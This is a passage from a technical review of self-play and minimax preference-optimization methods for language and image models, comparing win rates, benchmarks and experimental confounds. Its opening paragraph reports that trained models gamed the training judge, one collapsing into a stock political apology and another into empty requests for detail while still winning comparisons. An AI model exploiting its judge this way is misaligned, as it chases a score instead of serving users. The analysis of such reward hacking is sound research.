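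Both kinds of training produced models that exploited this. The model trained with RLOO, the reward-based method in the comparison, collapsed into a stock apology for being unable to discuss politics, and the judge still preferred it to the starting model 59 percent of the time. In a separate test of settings for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version of the Stackelberg method won 85 percent of comparisons with the starting model, but it answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. A high win rate under the training judge can therefore come from answers that hardly any user would want.

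### Benchmarks with a fixed opponent

AlpacaEval 2.0 avoids some of these problems. A GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of one opponent, GPT-4-Turbo, and the benchmark also reports a win rate adjusted for answer length. SPPO, the self-play method of Wu and colleagues, reached an adjusted win rate of 28.5 percent starting from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and 38.8 percent starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Each was more than 11 percentage points above the starting model's rate. SPPO was trained with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, so the gains carried over to a different and much larger judge.

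Taken literally, the Mistral result means the model's worst-case win rate is at most about 0.285. But GPT-4-Turbo can write answers that a seven-billion-parameter model cannot, and changing the training objective would not close that gap. A test of the objective should use an opponent policy that the same model could have learned.

Pásztor and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a separate 70-billion-parameter judge, then tested it on the same benchmark. The table compares the trained model with the starting model and with a published DPO model trained from the same starting point.

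| Model | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

DPO has the highest unadjusted win rate, but both Stackelberg policies overtake it after adjustment for length. The DPO model had also learned from frontier models' answers and feedback, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The ranking is different again on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The Follower has the highest adjusted win rate but scores lower on IFEval than the model it started from.

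Self-play has also spread to image generation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapted the INPO update to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. The method, Diff.-NPO, generated eight images per prompt, ranked them with five automated scoring models, and trained on the best and worst. The same five models scored the test images, and the only opponent was the original image model.

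Averaged over the five scorers, Diff.-NPO won 78.5 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 77.7 percent with the larger SDXL. On another set of prompts, the trained SDXL model won 85 percent of comparisons with the original model on the aesthetic score but only 46 percent on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. If only CLIP counted, an opponent could therefore beat the trained model by using the original one.

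Hu and colleagues define the duality gap but do not measure it for their trained models, and neither do the other studies. Pásztor and colleagues train their Follower against its own Leader, but none of the five teams freezes a finished language or image model and trains a new opponent to exploit it. Their win rates can show that a policy is exploitable, as with the smallest Nash-MD model, but not that its exploitability is low.

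### The objective or the fresh comparisons?

Self-play methods aim for a minimax winner, but they also generate new answers during training and collect new verdicts on them. Reward-based methods can also collect new answers and verdicts during training. Iterative DPO, for example, repeatedly samples answers from the latest model, has a judge compare them and trains on the results.

The image experiments come closest to separating the two explanations. Hu and colleagues compared Diff.-NPO with an online version of DPO that also trained on freshly generated pairs. In comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, online DPO won 74.8 percent and Diff.-NPO won 78.5 percent. Fresh pairs and a reward-based loss were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. A model trained only on the preferred images won just 50.9 percent, so fresh images alone were not enough.

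Even the remaining 3.7 percentage points may not come from the minimax objective. In this set-up, the two methods differ only in which earlier model anchors the update. Online DPO uses the original model, while the best version of Diff.-NPO weights the original and the previous round's model equally. The training pairs also contained no information about cycles within a set of images, because averaging the scorers' ranks put all eight in a single order. Hu and colleagues also found that INPO's squared loss, which has a stronger theoretical justification, did much worse than their logistic loss. They attribute this to training on the best and worst images, whereas the theory assumes random pairs with probabilistic verdicts.

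Wang and colleagues provide evidence that a changing opponent helps. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to give safer answers, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the starting model's on questions from eight safety categories, with no reported adjustment for length. Counting ties as half a win, the model won 65 percent of comparisons after one round of self-play and 85 percent after three. A version trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 57 percent.

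The paper concludes that training against a fixed opponent leads to overfitting, which fits the poor performance of the summarisation policy trained only against its starting model. However, the paper's method replaces the opponent and the reference policy at the same time, so some of the benefit may come from letting the model move further from its starting point, which a reward-based method could also do.

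For language models, the most relevant comparison is between SPPO and iterative versions of DPO and IPO, a related method that works directly with preference probabilities. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO did better than both on several benchmarks. Iterative DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as training raised their PairRM scores, while SPPO improved consistently, a difference that fresh data alone does not explain.

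The minimax objective doesn't clearly explain SPPO's advantage. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Calandriello and colleagues that repeated IPO training on a model's own answers also seeks an equilibrium of the preference game. If SPPO outperforms another method with the same goal, the advantage presumably comes from how it approximates the update. SPPO gives each answer its own target, while IPO and DPO fit only the difference between two answers. The summarisation results suggest something similar. Self-play and Nash-MD train on the same preference model, but only Nash-MD clearly beat the reward-trained policy when PaLM 2 was the judge.

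Fresh comparisons, a changing opponent and the details of the loss can therefore explain most of the measured gains. The minimax objective may also contribute, but these experiments were not designed to isolate its effect.

A better experiment would run a reward-based method and a self-play method with the same preference model, the same number of fresh answers and the same schedule for updating the reference policy. Researchers would then train a new opponent against each finished model and have people judge the results. If the minimax objective matters, its advantage should be largest on prompts where people's preferences form a cycle, and clearer against the trained opponents than against the starting model. On prompts where a single score explains the preferences, the two objectives have the same best answer, so any difference there would have another cause.
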